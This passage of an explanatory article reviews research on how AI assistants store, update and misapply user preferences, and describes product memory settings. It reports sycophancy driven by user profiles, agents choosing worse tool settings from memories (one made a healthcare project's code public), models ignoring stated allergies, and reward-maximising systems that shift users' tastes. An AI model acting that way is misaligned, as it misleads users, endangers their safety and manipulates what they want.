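| Replaced outright | She says she has given up coffee and now drinks tea | Replace it |
| Made doubtful by a life event | She likes late dinner bookings, then mentions a new baby | Check before relying on it |

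Confusing these cases causes different mistakes. An assistant that treats her request for gentle comments on a poem as a replacement for her earlier preference will criticise her reports too gently. One that treats her switch to tea as temporary will keep suggesting coffee shops.

### Preferences that belong to one context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out which preference belongs to which context. In one example, a researcher wants a paper with Dr Chen to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed before. The same researcher wants a paper with Dr Park to focus on computational methods, which Dr Park favours.

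The test has 756 simulated histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. In the past conversations, the user hints at a preference by objecting to the assistant's drafts until one is satisfactory. The model must then describe what the user will want this time. The best of the ten models tested, all now old, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 49% precision (the share of its description that was right) and 65% recall (the share of the user's real requirements that it covered).

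In a third of the histories, the user has the opposite preference in another context. In another third, the user once had the opposite preference in the same context but has since changed it. The team expected changed preferences to be harder than conflicting contexts, but most models did better on them. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 48 for changed preferences and 38 for conflicting contexts. The models seem to have relied most on recent conversations, which works when the user has changed their mind but fails when the latest conversation was about Dr Park and the new request concerns Dr Chen.

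Scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points for most models when the team supplied only the conversations that shared the current preference, so much of the difficulty lay in finding those conversations. Summarising each conversation beforehand raised the score of the smallest model, Mistral 7B, by 13 points but slightly lowered the scores of reasoning models, perhaps because the summaries lost detail.

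### Preferences that fade, spike or strengthen

Kim and colleagues invented the changes in their users' preferences, whereas *PersonaMem-v3* derives such changes from more than a million real social media actions recorded over 30 days. In these histories, an interest can strengthen, fade, narrow or reverse. The test also separates lasting preferences from short-term intentions, such as an interest in hotels that spikes before a trip and fades afterwards.

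Its method uses a points system to tell them apart. A supporting action such as a like adds 1 point to a possible preference, and an indirect sign such as lingering on a post adds half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is indirect, while a short-term intent needs only 3. A few days of hotel searches can therefore count as a short-term intent without becoming a lasting preference. The method treats a single contradictory action as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. Nearly 64% of the actions are skipped posts. The method ignores a single skip, since the user may have been busy, but treats many similar skips in a short time as dislike.

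The researchers chose these thresholds by trying them on this dataset, so another service would need its own. Thirty days is too short to distinguish a seasonal interest from one that has ended. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset uses artificial users, each drawn from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Some apparent changes of taste may come from mixing different people's histories.

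### What people want when a preference is in doubt

An assistant that suspects a change still has to decide how to reply. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and the University of Southern California, sorts the evidence for a preference into three states: established if the user has stated the preference and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has superseded it.

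In one simulated history, a university employee always books three-star hotels. While planning a reunion, she says "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." Her preference for three stars is now uncertain. She later comes to prefer four stars, so the stored preference is out of date. In this study, a preference counts as revised only until the user states the new one, so the assistant may have good evidence that three stars is wrong without knowing what should replace it.

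The assistant could act on the old preference and list three-star hotels. It could ask an open question about what she wants, or confirm whether three stars still applies. It could hedge by offering both kinds of hotel, or update by acknowledging the change and no longer assuming three stars. For each of 500 dialogues in five languages, three people each chose the reply they preferred.

| State of the preference | Act | Ask | Confirm | Hedge | Update |
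|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

Dey and colleagues used these choices to define which responses are suitable. For an established preference, only acting is suitable. For an uncertain one, asking, confirming and hedging are all suitable, and for a revised one, so is updating. The choices are strong evidence against acting on a doubtful preference, but they give little reason to prefer one alternative over another.

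The team then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, on about 25,000 turns of simulated conversation. The models wrote their own replies in one version of the test and chose from four replies in the other. Two of the four were suitable, so guessing would score 50%.

| Average of eight models | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a suitable response | 83% | 37% | 48% |
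| Chose a suitable response | 90% | 82% | 84% |
| Wrote a response that mainly acted on the old preference | 83% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.4 did best: 62% of its responses were suitable when preferences were uncertain, and 68% when preferences had been revised. People choosing from the four replies were right 92% of the time.

The scores for written replies depend partly on how the team treated mixed replies. Many replies acted on the old preference and added a question at the end, and the team classified each by its main approach. If a reply gets credit for any suitable element, the scores rise to 49% for uncertain preferences and 57% for revised ones. Both are still well below the models' scores when they chose from a list, although choosing is an easier task.

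The models could write the other kinds of reply, and when the team told them which kind to use, they used it 95% of the time. Their errors came from choosing the wrong kind. Similarly, the models writing formal letters tended to apply stored preferences that they could identify as unsuitable.

### Why prompting failed and training helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways of improving the replies without retraining the models. They explained the five responses, labelled each preference as established, uncertain or revised, asked for step-by-step reasoning, supplied examples, or picked the best of five attempts. Labelling the preferences and picking the best attempt each had almost no effect. Examples raised the share of suitable responses by 4.7 percentage points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. Prompts often made the models more cautious about everything,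 so they hedged even when the user's wishes were clear.

The researchers also examined the activations of four open models. Simple classifiers could use these to identify the state of the preference with 80.5% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, and the kind of reply the model was about to write with 70% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing or strengthening the signal for the preference's state barely changed the replies. The models apparently represented how doubtful a preference was without using that information to choose a response.

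The team therefore trained the four models to connect the two. An ordinary reward r_base averaged three scores: whether the response was suitable, whether a simulated user would accept it, and how well it was written. The new reward subtracted a penalty:

$$r=r_{\text{base}}-0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{model}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{people}}\right)$$

P_people is the row of the survey table for the current state. P_model is the mix of responses that a classifier reads from the model's activations over the first eight tokens, or word fragments, of its reply. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they move further apart. Suppose the preference is uncertain and the activations indicate a 90% chance of acting, with the rest spread evenly. The divergence is then about 1.9, which lowers the model's reward by 0.19, from a base reward between 0 and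 1.

| Average of four open models | Suitable responses | Accepted by the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 36% |
| Trained with the ordinary reward | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Trained with the penalty | 65.5% | 48% |

The penalty also helped the models deal with unfamiliar users. With the ordinary reward, suitable responses were 11.5 points less common for new kinds of user than for users like those in the training data. The penalty reduced this gap to 6.5 points. Both the training target and the definition of a suitable response came from the survey, so some of the improvement in the first column was to be expected. The simulated user's verdict is a more independent measure, and the penalty improved it by less than half as much.

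### Changes that the user never states

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case than the hotel example, where the user at least hinted that she might spend more. In this test, a user mentions a life event and the assistant must infer what it changes. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion, in which the assistant answers with probing questions. After becoming a chief executive, she wants direct frameworks instead, but she never tells the assistant that her preference has changed. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked.

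Real conversations rarely show when a preference changed, so the team's program first decides what a user wants at each point over six months and which events change it, then generates conversations to match. An event can change two to five related preferences at once. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new preferences, which sometimes appear in later conversations. The finished histories average about 4,300 turns. The model being tested then chooses among five replies to a new request, and if the preference has changed, one reply usually fits the old preference. The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users.

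To check that people could infer the changes, the team gave three annotators the old preference and what the user had said about the event. At least two annotators picked the intended new preference from five options on 86.7% of 60 questions, and all three did on 70%. The annotators had a much easier task than the models, which received the whole history and had to choose a full reply.

The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. They could do so because the team removed questions with obvious answers, keeping only those that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Models also struggled with unchanged preferences, and their average accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for changed ones. When models chose a wrong reply, they chose the outdated one 29.2%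 of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. Every model showed both patterns, but missed changes explain only a small part of the low scores.

A further experiment on 200 questions provides clearer evidence, and with newer models.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the conversations about the old preference, the event and the new preference | 27.0% | 58.0% |
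| Its own notes on those conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing thousands of irrelevant turns did not help, so the models had not simply lost the evidence in a long history. Accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon when the user stated the change in one added sentence. GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time, which suggests it also had trouble matching replies to a preference it had been told about.

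Memory systems that search for relevant text are poorly suited to this problem. For example, a message about a promotion shares few words with a question about being liked. One standard keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the search results, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42%.

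Another experiment apparently found a much larger gap between models and people. According to Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened Since* (2026), nine models made almost no mistakes when users stated a change, but scored 2.2% to 13.3% when an event implied it. People scored 93.3%. Barlark, a blog written by an AI model, summarises a research paper without naming the nine models, so these figures are weaker evidence than the others here. The post also reports that some models correctly explained in their reasoning what the event meant for the user, but were no more likely to act on it. This would fit Dey and colleagues' finding that models fail to use information they have.

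### Dropping a preference too soon, or asking too often

Most events don't change most of a person's preferences. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks to make their simulated users realistic. Participants described a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated those preferences before the event and again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that updated several preferences after every event would therefore usually be wrong, even about preferences the user had expected to change. The 17.5% figure excludes smaller shifts, and a serious illness or a new baby probably changes more than the average planned experience.

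Suppose that after an event there is an 80% chance that a stored preference still holds. In the LookOut example, the system acts without asking above 67%, so it should keep using the preference. But if a mistake would be as bad as LookOut's unwanted invitation to 20 colleagues, such as a booking the user can't cancel, 80% is below the threshold for acting and the system should confirm first.

Efforts to make models notice changes can make them discard preferences that still hold. Barlark reports that presenting the test as an ordinary conversation rather than an evaluation raised accuracy on implied changes by 52 points, but the models then began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

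Users also differ in how many questions they will put up with. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether assistants remember how people want to be helped, including when to ask, when to confirm and when to act alone. Four simulated users, based on disguised television characters, each worked with an assistant over 99 sessions representing four months. A user might let the assistant act freely at work but want to approve messages to family. Five events changed each user's wishes. For example, a user may want to confirm similar messages after the assistant sends one too early.

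Search-based memory systems chose how to help no better than an assistant with no memory. Storing notes in files improved the choices, but the assistant then applied preferences from one part of the user's life to another. Even with the correct preference available, models often reverted to their usual behaviour. A user who tells such an assistant to stop asking for confirmation may have to repeat the request several times.

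### Expiry dates and confirmation

Some preferences have an obvious end date. An assistant that stores "wants vegetarian restaurants in Lisbon" can attach the date of the flight home and stop using the entry afterwards. For preferences without an end date, it could reduce its confidence gradually. If h is the time after which half of such preferences no longer hold, and preferences lapse at a steady rate, the probability that one still holds after time t is

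$$P(\text{still holds})=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

With the thresholds from the LookOut example, the assistant should act on the preference while this probability is above two-thirds, ask the user to confirm it when the probability is between one-third and two-thirds, and return to its default below one-third.

| Kind of preference | Assumed half-life | Start confirming after | Stop using after |
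|---|---|---|---|
| Interest prompted by a purchase | 1 month | 18 days | 7 weeks |
| Taste in music for work | 1 year | 7 months | 19 months |
| Vegetarian diet | 10 years | 6 years | 16 years |

When the user confirms a preference, its half-life starts again. The half-lives in the table are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate real ones by asking the same people about their preferences repeatedly, as in the 13-week survey. The consequences of a mistake matter as well. An assistant should never let a nut allergy lapse silently, because forgetting a real allergy could kill the user, while keeping an outdated one would only rule out a few dishes.

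Users would soon tire of confirming stored entries on a schedule. The invented users in Yoon and colleagues' test of formal letters each had about 150 entries, so checking every entry once a year would mean about three questions a week. The assistant can avoid most of these by waiting until a doubtful preference would affect what it is about to do. For example, it can wait to ask the hotel user about star ratings until she books the reunion.

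Expiry dates help little when a life event makes a preference doubtful, which can happen the day after the user confirmed it. An assistant could mark the related preferences as uncertain after such an event, without deleting them. But the models in Dey and colleagues' study largely ignored such labels in their prompts, so the product might have to make the assistant ask the user before acting on a marked preference, instead of letting the model decide whether to ask.

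### When the assistant changes the preference

Restarting a stored preference's expiry period is safe only if the new evidence comes from the user. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors in place of celebrity-read editions. The user changes the subject by asking when her passport expires. The memory system nevertheless records that she prefers author-narrated audiobooks and that she chose one. When she later asks for another audiobook, all four agents tested follow this supposed preference without checking. If the memory system counted each resulting purchase as new evidence, the false preference would never expire.

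A suggestion can also create a real preference. Someone who hears enough author-narrated books may come to like them. Micah Carroll and co-authors studied this possibility in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, published in 2024. They let the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the system does. If θ_t stands for the user's preferences at step t and a_t for the system's action, a system that tries to please the user at every step maximises

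$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

Because a_t affects later values of θ, the system can raise this total by changing what the user wants. Suppose a reader gets 6 points of enjoyment a week from literary novels and 4 from thrillers. After three weeks of thrillers, her tastes shift, and she then gets 9 points a week from thrillers and 2 from literary novels.

| Whose tastes count | Ten weeks of novels | Ten weeks of thrillers |
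|---|---|---|
| Hers in each week, as they change | 60 | 75 |
| Her original tastes | 60 | 40 |
| Her tastes after the shift | 20 | 90 |

A system that adds up her enjoyment as it occurs will recommend thrillers, although at the start she would not have chosen to have her tastes changed. A system that looks only one week ahead will recommend novels. It has no incentive to change her tastes, but it could still change them by accident. Judging everything by her original tastes would protect her from manipulation, but it would also hold her to those tastes if a friend led her to love thrillers. Carroll and co-authors compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either permits influence that the user might not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

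An earlier paper by Carroll and co-authors, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), proposes that developers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it, and penalise changes outside a range considered safe. One option is to base the safe range on how people's tastes would have developed without the system. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still kept them engaged. In practice, it is hard to estimate how tastes would have developed without the system, because the available records come from people whose tastes an earlier recommender had already influenced.

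## Remembered preferences that distort facts, safety advice and tool use

A stored preference can be accurate and current but still lead to a bad result. Suppose an agent has learned that a shop owner skims novels because she hates waiting. She asks it to merge a large product catalogue into her live database, and the merging tool offers a "quick" check or a "comprehensive" one. If the agent picks "quick" because she is impatient, it applies a true fact about her to a task that needs the comprehensive check.

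### Habits that change an agent's settings

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example and calls the effect tool drift. Agents act by calling tools, which are programs with settings such as a price tier, a time limit or a level of checking. A user can spot a joke in a draft letter, but she rarely sees these settings before the tool runs.

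The team wrote 105 professional tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. They paired each task with five or six memories from the user's private life that showed one of five traits: impatience, thrift, a liking for simplicity, comfort with risk, or self-reliance. Each model did each task five times with these memories, five times with equally detailed memories that showed no such trait, and five times with neither. The team then calculated

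$$r_c=\frac{|D_c|}{|P^{*}|},\qquad \text{drift}=r_{\text{trait}}-r_{\text{neutral}}$$

P\* is the set of settings that matter to the task. D_c is the subset of P\* for which the model chooses a worse value under memory condition c than it does without memories. If four settings matter, and the trait memories worsen two of them while the neutral memories worsen none, the drift is 0.5.

All eight models drifted, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Depending on the model, the trait memories worsened 38% to 83% of the settings that mattered, while the neutral memories worsened 5% to 12%. The scenarios were deliberately worst cases. An automated process revised each one over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the researchers used the most effective version. The percentages therefore don't measure how often drift happens in ordinary use.

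Some of the memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the team swapped in memories that showed the same trait but were written for a different task, drift fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matching words therefore explain much of the drift in GPT-5.4 but little of it in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Real tools have settings of this kind too. The team scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. They then tried to induce drift in GPT-5.2 using copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. In one case, memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a healthcare project's code public instead of private.

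The trait memories shifted Llama 3.3 70B's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to behave that way. When the researchers shifted the activations in the opposite direction as the model made its choice, 49 of 66 worsened tool calls returned to the correct value. The model apparently treats a memory such as "she skims novels" much like the instruction "always be quick". Memory products can add to the problem, because those in the study often dropped the private context when they stored a preference.

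Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory, but this was easy because the tasks kept private life and work strictly apart. On 50 cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant ones. Recognising a memory as relevant to meal planning, for instance, required inferring that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics is probably vegetarian.

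### Profiles that make assistants agree

A profile can also change what an assistant presents as true. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examine sycophancy, counting only cases where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. They look for its source in human feedback, the rules given to AI judges, and personalisation.

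Human feedback explains less of AI systems' tendency to agree with users than researchers have often assumed. In three public collections of the comparisons used to train reward models, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote for the answer they like, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose organisers recruited people in five countries to capture diverse values.

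Developers also train models with AI judges, which score answers against written rules. The team had Claude Opus write rules for 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage flattery. Its rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Copies of Llama 3.2 3B trained to favour these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained to favour their opposites. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so the increase depends on how the rules define a value.

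To test personalisation, the team wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get an assistant to agree with a particular invented user. They sent the same messages to 14 models and varied only the text that came before each message.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long personal conversation with the user | +3.53 |
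| The profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, without the profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics, without the profile | −1.45 |

The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference. Accurate information about the user caused the increase, so improving the profile would not help. The increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94), so the profile affected the models no less when a mistake would matter more. The users and messages were artificial, so these figures measure the models' susceptibility, not how often real assistants flatter people.

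*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested working memory systems and found larger effects. In one example, the assistant remembers that the user is an engineer at an electric car company, and the user asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars at once, since they "produce zero emissions in all cases". A score of 100 means the model fully resists flattery. The ranges cover four memory systems.

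| Model | False factual claims, no memory | The same, with memory | One-sided value judgements, no memory | The same, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 38–44 | 83 | 43–51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 56–62 | 88 | 56–67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 52–60 | 94 | 50–60 |

Memory also made models more likely to confirm things the user had never told them, such as that they had studied in Germany. GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions fell from 68 to between 22 and 27.

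These drops are large partly because of how the team chose the questions. Reviewers kept a question only if an answer written with memory seemed inappropriate compared with one written without it, so the test leaves out cases where memory did no harm. The models tested are also old. The team tried five ways of filtering or condensing the memories before the model answered. Those that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, often made the model worse at recalling facts about the user.

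Users may come to believe the resulting errors. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which small language models played learners and asked larger models, playing teachers, about unfamiliar facts. The learners' final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher had access to a user's history. All the models, including the teachers, were small by current standards, and a person might notice an odd answer that a small model would accept.

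### Assistants that ignore an allergy

Models can also make the opposite mistake and ignore something about the user that should change the answer. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on conversations in which the user first mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma. After three trivia questions, the user asks about an activity that could harm them, such as climbing Kilimanjaro with a lung disease. To pass, the model only had to mention the problem and take it into account.

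With nobody else involved, models passed 75.1% of the time on average. In other versions, the user also mentions people who would love the activity, such as a partner who adores pad thai when the user has a severe peanut allergy. The pass rate fell by 22 points with one such person and reached 43.2% with three. It fell much less when the user mentioned three people with unrelated wishes, so the longer conversation was not the main cause. The models were putting other people's enjoyment ahead of the user's safety.

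Asking six of the models to be "helpful and harmless" barely improved their results when two other people were involved. Asking them to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints" raised the pass rate from 47.8% to 94.6%, so they could evidently use the information when prompted to consider it. The test also required models to answer briefly and ask no questions, although asking people what they want is often the sensible response when a group's wishes conflict.

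Newer models still fail when the danger is less obvious. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a recipe for macarons, which normally contain almond flour. GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of 125 such requests correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, but at most 14.4% when one of six memory systems had to find the fact, because a search detects little connection between "allergy" and "macaron". Several of these systems recalled nearly every fact when asked directly, so a user who checked whether her assistant remembered the allergy would be wrongly reassured. Keeping a simple profile in every prompt raised the score to 68.8%.

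Models do not always act on a preference, even when it is in the prompt. The best system in *Know It, Act on It*, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The researchers also traced 722 failures by the memory system Mem0. In 31%, the search had missed the relevant conversation. In 53%, the model could not extract the preference even when the researchers supplied that conversation. In the remaining 16%, the model ignored the preference even when the prompt stated it outright.

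The same weakness appears in answers to health questions. In *MedMemoryBench* (2026), the memory system Letta answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions correctly and did worst, at 58.3%, on those that depended on a patient's personal constraints. Some assistants also compress long conversations to save computer memory. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) tested compression methods on simulated conversations in which users mentioned facts such as a drug allergy in passing, and found that none of the methods preserved the allergy. When the user later asked about it, the assistants at least asked for the missing information again.

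### Separating manner from substance

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting preferences shape the style of an answer, such as its tone, length and format, but not matters of fact or safety. It summarises this rule as "Vary the wrapping, not the contents." OpenAI's ranking of its defaults similarly lets a user's history change style but not truthfulness.

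Preferences should sometimes change more than an assistant's manner. A taste for Thai food should change which restaurant it recommends, but not what it says about the restaurant's hygiene record. An allergy is a fact about the user, not a preference, so it should change the advice. A product could therefore keep allergies in every prompt while withholding habits and tastes from an agent that is setting up a professional tool. Using a single relevance filter for both would risk discarding the allergy.

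Yousefi and colleagues tested whether AI models give different people the same facts. Six models answered four questions about quitting smoking from 12 invented users aged 16 to 68, some of whom claimed medical expertise. GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Five of the six models gave fewer basic facts to self-described experts than to novices. Of the seven facts on the researchers' list, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave two to a lung specialist who secretly smoked and three to a teenage novice. The model may have inferred, plausibly, that a specialist already knew the facts, but knowing them does not mean he had considered using the treatments himself.

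The researchers then added a "factual floor" to the prompt, a list of facts that every user should receive when relevant, whatever the tone. The gap between age groups narrowed by 25 to 62 percentage points. But Grok 4.3's answers became half as long, and the share mentioning health risks fell from 83% to 63%, although the prompt asked for this information, so a developer would need to check each model separately.

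Teenagers are a hard case because the medicines are not approved for them in the United States. Equal treatment is therefore not the right aim, but an assistant can still name a medicine and explain why doctors do not usually offer it at 16. The prompt already made an exception for pregnancy, where the medical guidance differs. With that exception in place, most of the models named the medicines and warned against them, while Grok mostly left them out.

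Persuasion is harder to classify as style or substance. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three similar shares, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. Matching the AI's style to the person's personality had no reliable effect. Fitting its arguments to the person's circumstances and values raised the proportion who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, with the same evidence and recommendation. Participants felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. The choice of what to emphasise therefore counts as substance, even when the facts stay the same.

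Preferences about length and format can also remove information the user needs. A user who likes short answers should still get the warning that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol. In one of the real tools that Dabas and colleagues examined, a preference for simplicity changed a project plan from a timeline to a list, and the list didn't show which stages depended on others. The type of preference matters less than whether applying it removes something that could change what the user decides or does.

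That test is less useful for value judgements. If a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, the question may have no factual answer. The assistant can use what it knows of her values to understand her reasons, but it should still raise her brother's likely view if the conversation has left it out.

### A patient who wants no discouraging statistics

Suppose a woman in treatment for cancer tells her assistant that she does not want discouraging statistics. This is a stated preference, but it also affects which facts she hears. Ignoring it would be unkind, and people may reasonably choose not to know their odds. What the assistant can leave out depends on what she asks.

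| Her request | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| What to eat during chemotherapy | Answer without survival figures, which she does not need for this |
| Whether she will be all right | Avoid promising that she will, and offer to discuss her outlook if she wants to |
| Which of two treatments to choose | Say that survival differs between them, and ask whether she wants the figures or would rather go through them with her doctor |
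| What to do about a sudden fever | Tell her to contact her cancer team urgently, which requires no statistics |
| Survival rates for an article she is writing | Give the figures, because she has now asked for them |

The assistant should not follow her wording literally. If it quotes the encouraging figures and drops the discouraging ones, it may give her a false picture even if every sentence is true. Leaving out survival figures altogether is safer, provided she knows that the assistant is doing so. The assistant must also stop withholding them when she relies on a false belief. If she says she can skip her remaining treatment because she feels well, it must correct her. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a response can count as inappropriate agreement just for omitting a relevant concern.

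The case changes again if the assistant only inferred the preference because she once closed a page of survival rates. She may have closed it because she was upset or because she had found the number she wanted. Hiding medical information on that evidence could leave her unaware that there was anything to ask about, so the assistant should ask her how much she wants to know.

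## What users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can see and change

Suppose the assistant concluded from one closed page that the cancer patient avoids statistics, and stored that conclusion. She can correct it only if she can find it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have settings pages where users can read what the product remembers about them. The pages differ in how much they show, and fully deleting a fact often takes more than one step.

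### What each product remembers

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists what ChatGPT may use, depending on the user's plan and region: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT used to keep a list of separate notes, but the newer version keeps a broad summary and revises it over time. In an OpenAI example reported by Android Authority, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the holiday ends.

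Gemini can also use past chats, the user's saved instructions, and other Google services that the user connects. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes asking Gemini about tyres for his minivan. It suggested an all-weather set because his photos showed family road trips to Oklahoma.

In November 2026 Google added a page that shows what Gemini has gathered about the user. It sorts details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026). The user can edit or remove these details and see a history of changes. Google officially offers the page only to adult subscribers in the United States who use Gemini in English, but Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app.

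Claude saves short files on separate topics while the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude shares these files with Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Each project has a separate memory, so a user who wants blunt comments on her reports and gentle ones on her poems could keep the two in different projects. ChatGPT has a similar option for projects.

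| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | In 2025, on in most countries and off in the EU | Connected apps off | On for personal plans, off for organisations |
| What the user can read | A summary that may leave things out | A summary sorted by subject | A list of topics |
| How to correct it | Edit the summary or say so in a chat | Edit the summary or say so in a chat | Edit the topic or say so in a chat |
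| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Temporary chat | Incognito chat |
| How to remove a fact | Delete it from the summary, saved memories, chats and files, and disconnect any app that holds it | Delete the chats that mention it and disconnect any app that holds it | Delete the topic, and the chat if Claude can search past chats |

The last row is long because these products keep several copies of the same fact. If a ChatGPT user mentions her divorce in a chat, ChatGPT can also store it as a saved memory, and deleting either one leaves the other in place. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but does not delete the source. Turning memory off does not delete past chats either, so ChatGPT may form the same memory again if she turns it back on.

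Gemini has a similar problem with connected apps. Google explained in a help page from early 2026, before the memory summary existed, that the same fact may be in both Gmail and a past chat, so disconnecting Gmail or deleting the chat may not be enough on its own. The user could delete the e-mail, but Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

In the older version of Claude's memory, which some organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removes it from memory. In the current version, the memories stay until the user deletes them separately, so someone used to the older version could wrongly believe that she had erased something.

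### Facts the user stated and conclusions the system drew

In 2025 ChatGPT kept what a user said separate from its conclusions about her, which are harder to check. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, reproduces the text that ChatGPT received about its user. One section listed saved memories, such as a liking for ice cream, and another contained notes on "assumed user preferences based on past conversations". A user who checked only her saved memories would have missed those notes.

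The newer summary covers more, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it does not display individually. ChatGPT may therefore draw on information that a user would object to but cannot see in the summary.

Gemini also makes inferences. In Woodward's example, a parent has hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini may infer that he loves golf, when he goes because he loves his son, who plays. If the profile then contains "enjoys golf", the entry looks the same as one he typed himself. To judge it, he would need to know it came from photos.

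All three products give some of this evidence, mostly when they use a memory. ChatGPT can list the chats, files or e-mails that contributed to an answer, though the list may be incomplete. The user can mark an item as not relevant. Claude links to past chats when it refers to them. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini shows a label when it has used saved information, but the label is sometimes wrong.

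Even a saved fact is usually a paraphrase. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 1,200 donated ChatGPT histories and found 12,112 stored memories across 766 of them, or about 16 for each user who had any. ChatGPT had written these memories in its own words, so a user who checks them is also checking a summary of what she said.

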